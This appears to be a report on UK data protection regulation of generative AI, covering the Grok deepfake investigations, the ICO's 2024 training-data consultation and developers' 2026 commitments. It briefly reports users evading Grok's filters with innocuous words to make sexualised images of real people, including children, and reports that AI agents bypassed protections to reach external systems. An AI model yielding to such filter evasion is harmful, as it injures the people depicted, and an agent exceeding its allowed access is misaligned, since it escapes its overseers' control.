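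### Grok and the images

People can use Grok inside the social network X, including by tagging the @Grok account in a public thread, or through a separate app and website. *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.’s and X.AI LLC’s compliance with PIPEDA* (2026), a report by the Privacy Commissioner of Canada under the federal privacy law for businesses, describes how sexualised Grok images of real people, including children, spread. Grok could already edit pictures when, on 23 and 24 December 2025, an "Edit Image" button appeared on images on X, including those posted by other people. Users soon got around the filters with innocent-looking words such as "floss" and had Grok produce such images.

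The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaigning non-profit, estimated that Grok made about 3 million such images between 29 December and 8 January, including more than 23,000 of children. The Canadian commissioner took no position on the number but noted that the companies did not deny the images existed.

The ICO contacted X and xAI on 7 January to ask how they were complying with data protection law, according to its *Statement in response to Grok AI on X* (2026). On 3 February, the ICO (2026) opened formal investigations into xAI and X Internet Unlimited Company, which provides X in the UK. It is examining whether the companies used personal data lawfully, fairly and transparently, and whether they built adequate safeguards into Grok's design and deployment. According to the law firm RPC's *ICO opens formal investigations into X’s data processing regarding Grok AI* (2026), the ICO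 is also examining whether the companies identified and reduced the risks of manipulated images of real people. The ICO had not reached a view on these questions when it opened the investigations.

The companies' duties may depend largely on who was the controller. A user chooses the photograph and asks for the change, and the companies told the Canadian commissioner that users "bear primary responsibility" for what they generate. If the ICO accepted that users alone decided why and how Grok used the photographs, most of these duties would not fall on the companies. But xAI built and ran the tool, and X put a button for it next to other people's pictures, so the companies made many of the decisions about how it used personal data. If they were controllers, they would struggle to show a lawful basis, because the people in the images had not consented and their interests would almost certainly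 outweigh any legitimate interest in making the images.

### Why Ofcom could not do this alone

Ofcom, the UK's online safety regulator, opened an investigation of X three weeks before the ICO did. The table draws on the ICO's announcement and Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026).

| | ICO | Ofcom |
|---|---|---|
| Law | UK GDPR and Data Protection Act 2018 | Online Safety Act 2023 |
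| Opened | 3 February 2026 | 12 January 2026 |
| Companies | X and xAI | X |
| Main question | Did they use people's data lawfully and with adequate safeguards? | Did X assess and limit the risk of illegal content, and remove it quickly? |
| Maximum fine (whichever is higher) | £17.5m or 4% of worldwide turnover | £18m or 10% of qualifying worldwide revenue |

The Online Safety Act mainly covers content that users share with each other or find through a search service, so it applies to a sexualised image posted on X. It generally does not apply to images made privately in the separate Grok app unless they are pornographic, and then the main duty is to keep children from seeing them. Ofcom (2026) said that it therefore could not investigate the creation of illegal images by the separate app. Data protection law, however, applies to the use of somebody's photograph even if nobody shares the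 result. The ICO's investigation also covers how xAI developed Grok.

On 14 October, Ofcom narrowed its case to X's duties on illegal content, after X changed its age checks for pornography. The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) cited a Reuters finding that Grok still made sexualised images when users said the subjects had not consented, but did not give the date of the Reuters test.

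### From the document to the output

In the My AI case, the ICO could reach a decision by comparing Snap's DPIA with the list in Article 35, without showing that the chatbot had harmed anybody. With Grok, the harm had already happened, and a better DPIA would not undo it or show that the filters now work. The ICO has to examine the technical design and decide how much misuse the company should have expected and prevented.

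The Canadian evidence also shows how little a DPIA can achieve. xAI's privacy impact assessment for Grok rated the occasional generation of sexualised deepfakes a "low" risk because of existing safeguards. xAI did not assess the @Grok account separately because it considered the account just another way to reach the same services. The Privacy Commissioner of Canada disagreed because @Grok posted its images publicly, and most of the reported abuse involved that account. X did not add the newer image generator, Grok Imagine, to its own assessment until March 2026, eight months after xAI introduced it. The companies may have written different assessments for the UK. But if the UK versions were similar, the ICO would have to say that a risk rating was wrong, which it avoided doing with Snap.

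In June 2026, the Canadian commissioner, Philippe Dufresne, found that both companies had broken the law by using people's data for sexualised deepfakes without valid consent and for an inappropriate purpose. The ICO had published no finding by then. The Canadian investigation took less than five months, but the companies refused Dufresne's recommendation to suspend Grok Imagine until they could show that its safeguards worked. He said he lacked the powers to enforce the law effectively, according to *OPC finds Grok chatbot and deepfakes violated Canada's privacy law*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. The ICO could have backed a similar finding with a binding order and a fine.

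Other cases may settle parts of the question. In February, Ireland's Data Protection Commission (2026) opened an inquiry into the same kind of images of people in the EU and the wider European Economic Area. In July, the Labour MP Jess Asato asked the High Court to order xAI to build permanent safeguards into Grok, which had made sexualised images of her. *UK MP asks High Court to force xAI to stop Grok* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes her claim as a test of an AI company's liability for what its system produces.

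By early December 2026, ten months after the Grok investigations opened, neither the ICO nor the Information Commission had published any findings. The My AI investigation had led to a preliminary notice in three and a half months. Edwards stepped back about three weeks after the Grok investigations began, but there is no evidence that his absence delayed them. They had more likely taken longer because the ICO had to investigate two companies and the design of an image generator while coordinating with Ofcom and regulators abroad.

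## The generative AI consultation and the commitments from model developers

The My AI and Grok investigations dealt with chatbots already on the market. During 2024 the ICO also looked at the training of the models behind such products, and at whether a company has a lawful basis for using people's data, a question it had left open in the Snap investigation. Between January and August it published five papers, each giving its provisional view on one part of the law and asking for evidence. The ICO (2024) published its response in December.

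| Question | Responses (organisations / public) | Position in December 2024 | Changed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| What lawful basis allows web scraping for training? | 77 / 16 | Only legitimate interests, if the developer passes all three parts of the test | Yes |
| How specific must the purpose be? | 46 / 1 | Training a model and building a product on it are separate purposes, and the controller must define each | No |
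| How accurate must the data and outputs be? | 25 / 1 | It depends on what people will use the model for | No |
| How can people exercise their rights? | 28 / 3 | Developers must design systems that let them answer requests | Yes |
| Who is the controller? | 16 / 1 | Whoever really controls the use of the data, often the developer and its business customer jointly | No |

The ICO counted 192 organisations and 22 members of the public as respondents. The figure for organisations is the sum of the five rounds, so an organisation that answered several rounds was probably counted several times. The creative industries sent the most responses in each of the first four rounds, and the technology sector sent the most in the fifth. The ICO also held roundtables with both groups and with civil society organisations. Only 69 responses came through its survey, and 43 of those agreed with its initial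 analysis. The survey is therefore weak evidence of support, especially on individual rights, where it drew six responses.

### Why only legitimate interests was left

The UK GDPR then listed six lawful bases, and the ICO ruled out five of them for scraping. Developers have no contract with the people whose words they copy, and no law obliges them to scrape. The vital interests basis does not apply because training a model does not save lives. The public task basis requires an activity set out in law or an official role. Commercial developers have neither, and a public body that trains models is very unlikely to have either.

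Consent needed more explanation because respondents from the creative industries often proposed it. People have no contact with the developer and could not have foreseen this use when they posted. They must also be able to withdraw consent, and the developer might then have to retrain the model at great expense. The ICO added that a creator may not be able to consent freely to a more powerful company, and that consent in data protection law is different from permission under copyright. The public therefore loses the lawful basis that would give people most control, partly because developers have built systems in which it is expensive to honour a withdrawal of consent.

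### Purpose, necessity and balance

For the purpose part of the legitimate interests test, developers cited commercial and social benefits. Several respondents argued that all generative AI is innovative and that innovation is good for society. The ICO did not accept this as sufficient and told developers to state a specific interest and produce evidence of the benefits. A vague interest does not automatically fail, but it will carry less weight against people's rights in the balancing test.

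The ICO partly changed its mind about whether developers need to scrape data to train generative AI. In January 2024, it thought most training probably needed the volume of data that scraping provides. Developers agreed, and said that large and varied datasets also reduce bias and error. Respondents from the creative industries replied that developers could license data from publishers, and the ICO received evidence of publishers that collect personal data directly from people and license it openly. By December, the ICO no longer considered the question settled. A developer that scrapes must now explain why it cannot use another source.

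This moved the burden of proof but did not prohibit anything. The ICO did not find that licensed data could replace scraped data for a large model, and it called the potential of synthetic data (artificial data that imitates real data) an open question. It accepted that more limited use of scraped data would probably be a net cost to developers.

On the balancing test, civil society groups and the creative industries argued that people's rights should usually take priority, because people do not know about the scraping and cannot judge its effects on them. Developers again cited the benefits to society. They also argued that informing each person would take disproportionate effort, which the law accepts as a reason not to do so, and that a public notice saying they used "publicly accessible information" was enough.

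The ICO mostly sided with the critics on the facts. It called scraping data to train models a high-risk and "invisible" use of data, and said developers would struggle to pass the balancing test if poor transparency stopped people from exercising their rights. It found that many developers were not meeting their basic duty to inform people. Respondents suggested many technical safeguards, but the ICO received too little verifiable evidence to judge whether they worked. It also rejected the idea that people expect a practice just because it is common in the industry. Developers must also consider loss of income, such as when a company uses a fashion model's data to create an avatar that replaces her in a show.

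Creative industry respondents also argued that scraping breaches copyright and is therefore unlawful under data protection law too. The ICO agreed that a breach of copyright would have that effect, but said it could not decide whether one had occurred.

### An invented example: the parents' forum

Suppose a developer wants its chatbot to write conversational English, so it copies ten years of posts from a public forum for parents, including a board about illness. In one post, a woman writes under her own name that she takes lithium for bipolar disorder. In another, a man names his sister and describes her miscarriage.

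The developer should pass the purpose test if it clearly describes the product and its benefits. The necessity test is harder, because the developer must explain why licensed conversations would not be enough and why it needs the illness board as well as the discussions of schools and bedtimes. If the chatbot would be just as good without that board, the developer does not need to copy it. The balancing test is harder still, since members wrote for other parents and are unlikely ever to see a notice on an AI company's website. The developer would have a better case if it left out the illness board, removed names, told the public which forum it had used and let members object before training began.

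Even if the developer passed all three parts, it would still have to meet one of the conditions in Article 9 of the UK GDPR for the health posts, because they contain special category data. This is the law's term for sensitive information such as health details. One condition is explicit consent, which the developer cannot realistically get from everybody. Another covers information that people have manifestly made public themselves. It might cover the woman's post, but the sister did not publish anything.

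The developer might reply that it wanted the posts for their style, not for information about anyone's health. Many developers told the ICO something similar, and the ICO answered that the law applies whether or not they meant to collect such data. It allowed one exception, for sensitive facts that could be inferred from the data but that the developer does not intend to infer. This might cover a post asking which playgrounds have wheelchair access, but it would not cover the post about lithium.

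In *Mind the gap*, a comparison of the British and EU positions, the lawyer Jameson writes that no Article 9 condition applies neatly to model development in general. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's regulators, has proposed a partial answer in draft guidelines. It would sometimes tolerate the accidental collection of sensitive data if the activity resembles a search engine's and the developer did not intend to collect the data, could not easily have predicted it, and takes steps to stop it from spreading. The developer in the example would probably not meet these conditions for the illness board, because its contents were obvious from the start. The ICO had warned in 2024 that court decisions about search engines might not carry over to generative AI, which creates new content and makes it harder for people to have their data removed.

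### Purpose, accuracy and the controller

The ICO kept its original positions on purpose limitation, accuracy and who the controller is, but respondents disagreed about how to apply them. Purpose limitation requires a controller to collect data for specific, explicit purposes and not reuse it for incompatible ones. Developers said they could not predict all the uses of a general model. Civil society and creative industry respondents thought "developing a model" was too broad to count as a purpose. The ICO said a company that reuses old data for training should check whether this is compatible with its original reason for collecting it. Respondents on all sides asked for examples of a sufficiently specific purpose, but the ICO said only that it would consider this for later guidance.

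The ICO said a model that people rely on for facts needs to be more accurate than one used for inspiration. One large developer said it could not check every personal detail in its training data against a reliable source. The ICO accepted that checking has limits, but still expects developers to understand how accurate their data is and to tell others. A law firm objected that if disclaimers are enough, developers will have less reason to improve their models. The ICO had no strong answer because it had received little evidence on which technical measures work.

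Developers accepted that they are controllers for training. Many wanted to be treated only as processors, organisations that use data on a controller's instructions, once another business puts the model into its product. The ICO replied that a contract cannot settle a developer's role if it does not match what happens in practice. A developer that offers access to a model but keeps it closed has already decided on the model's training data, design and safeguards, so it will often share responsibility with the customer. The ICO rejected the argument that a developer is still only a processor when it uses a customer's data to improve its own model.

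### Why a model cannot easily forget someone

An ordinary database keeps a customer's record in a known place, so the company can find and delete it, but a language model has no such record. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, and a single forum post may slightly affect a great many of them, as will millions of other texts. Deleting the post from the training dataset does not reverse those adjustments in a model already trained on it.

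The surest remedy is to retrain the model without the post, but developers told the ICO this was impractical. Researchers are working on machine unlearning, which adjusts the parameters to remove the influence of particular data, but the ICO said the techniques available in 2024 did not work at the scale of large models. Developers preferred output filters, which block certain answers. The ICO pointed out that a filter leaves the data in the model, and civil society groups noted that users can get around filters with carefully worded prompts.

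Some developers denied that models store personal data. The ICO disagreed, though it wanted more research into when someone can retrieve that data. Poireault (2026), in *Major AI Firms Pledge Data Protection Changes Following ICO Push*, reports that the regulator later warned of growing evidence that training data can be extracted, which may include passwords and email signatures.

The ICO tightened its position on Article 11, which relaxes some duties when a controller cannot identify the person concerned. Technology trade bodies wanted to rely on it, but the ICO said a developer must show that it cannot identify the person making a request, and must let them supply details that would help. The ICO also noted that the right to erasure is not absolute. A developer that relies on legitimate interests can refuse an erasure request if it has overriding grounds, but it has to consider each case.

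The ICO added that where a company has no effective means of answering such requests, its use of the data "may be unlawful". If the ICO enforced that strictly, many existing models would be in legal doubt. Civil society groups drew this conclusion and wanted developers to retrain non-compliant models on lawful data. The ICO instead asked developers for better transparency as a first step.

### From consultation to supervision

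In *Generative AI developers, it's time to tell people* (2024), published with the response, the ICO said there was "no excuse" for developers not to build data protection into their products from the start. By then it was also dealing with individual companies. In June 2024, Meta paused a plan to train AI on UK users' Facebook and Instagram posts. It went ahead that September after making it simpler for users to object, and LinkedIn suspended similar training the same month. The ICO did not give Meta's plan regulatory approval but did not stop it either, a decision the Open Rights Group later criticised.

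The ICO's *We're influencing change to AI products and services* (2026) credits the regulator's work with changes at Meta, LinkedIn and Microsoft. It describes these changes only in general terms: better transparency and security, and a halt to some uses of data until the companies could meet their legal obligations. It also claims that an estimated 18 million people will benefit, but that figure is only the estimated number of people in the UK who use AI.

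In June 2025, the ICO launched an AI and biometrics strategy, which also covered automated decisions and applied to both the private and public sectors. At the launch, Edwards said that reckless uses of new technologies, not the technologies themselves, threatened public trust. He repeated his usual position that the same data protection principles still applied, but the ICO now backed it with closer supervision. That year it set up a programme to examine foundation model developers and selected 11 of them. *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents* (Stan, 2026) reports that the ICO based its choice on the risk of non-compliance, UK market share and the use of higher-risk training data.

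Ministers were more interested in growth, and in January 2026 the Technology Secretary and the Business Secretary asked the ICO to publish a plan for "safe AI-powered innovation" by the end of May. In a letter that month, the ICO (2026) was already presenting its work in economic terms, estimating that it had generated about £233 million of value for UK businesses over five years.

The ICO (2026) replied to ministers on 29 May, three months after Edwards stepped back from his duties. It promised further work on a code of practice, consumer trust and certainty for business. Privacy Laws & Business' *ICO updates AI plans for 2026/27* lists other promises, including guidance on agentic AI, a guide for the public on how AI tools use their data, and help for small firms and public bodies that buy ready-made AI services. These would mostly help people who use or buy AI, and would do less for people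 whose old posts are in a training dataset.

The planned statutory code of practice on AI and automated decision-making could matter more than a consultation response, because courts and tribunals must take such a code into account where it is relevant. But in October, DIGIT's *ICO Secures Better Data Protection from AI Developers* (2026) still described the code as forthcoming. The regulator also planned to use evidence about AI agents that it was collecting until late November, so the final code is unlikely to appear soon.

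### What ten developers promised

The Information Commission published the results of the supervision programme on 8 October 2026, eight days after it replaced the ICO and more than three months after Edwards resigned. A report called *Building trust and transparency into generative AI development* accompanied them. Ten developers had made changes or committed to making them: Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cohere, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Stability AI. The eleventh company in the programme was xAI, but the regulator had paused that work when it opened the Grok investigation.

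The changes consist of clearer information about how personal data is used, better ways for people to exercise their rights, and tougher assessments of safeguards. Privacy Laws & Business gives Anthropic and Apple as examples. Anthropic updated its privacy policy for non-users to explain the different purposes for which it uses personal data while developing a model. Apple said it would update its privacy documents and written legitimate interests assessment to cover its purposes, its safety measures and the filters it uses to exclude data.

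Both examples address the ICO's 2024 criticisms of vague purposes and poor transparency. They should make it easier for outsiders to check whether a company passes the legitimate interests test. But they are changes to documents, and neither requires the company to scrape less or remove anyone's data from a model. The promised improvements to people's rights could be more useful, provided they cover people who never signed up for the product.

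The Commission also said that current training practices make it technically difficult to comply with UK data protection law, and that it was raising these "boundaries of the law" with the government. Heaton (2026), in *The ICO is asking how businesses control AI agents. Can you answer?*, lists removing someone's details from a trained model among the problems the regulator accepts are still open. Special category data is another, despite the position the Commission set out in its report.

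The regulator was right to be candid about this, but it had taken a firmer line in 2024, when it insisted that data protection law contained no "AI exemption". Raising the problem with ministers could lead to clearer rules that developers can follow, or to a law rewritten to fit what developers already do, which would reward the companies that went ahead before solving the problem.

The Commission says it is monitoring each developer's progress against its commitments. It will keep working with companies that engage constructively, and will intervene where an organisation exposes people to avoidable harm or goes ahead without adequate safeguards. News reports of the announcement mention no deadlines and no fixed penalty for breaking a commitment. Doing so would not in itself break the law, though the Commission could still investigate a developer under its ordinary powers.

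### The questions about AI agents

On the same day, the Commission opened a call for evidence on agentic AI, asking developers, businesses and other experts how they manage its data protection risks. The call closed on 20 November. The Commission had also made enquiries with OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the government's AI Security Institute, after reports that agents had bypassed protections and reached external systems such as Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Richard Nevinson, the Commission's director of technology regulation, said that an agent's autonomy "is not an excuse for poor compliance".

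That leaves open whose compliance he meant. Heaton, a technology consultant, tells businesses that responsibility for an agent they set up lies mostly with them rather than the developer. The ICO's 2024 position was less favourable to developers, since it expected many of them to share responsibility for closed models after release. Responsibility for an agent is harder to divide, because the business chooses the task, the developer has shaped how the model behaves, and neither may have chosen the step that exposed somebody's data.
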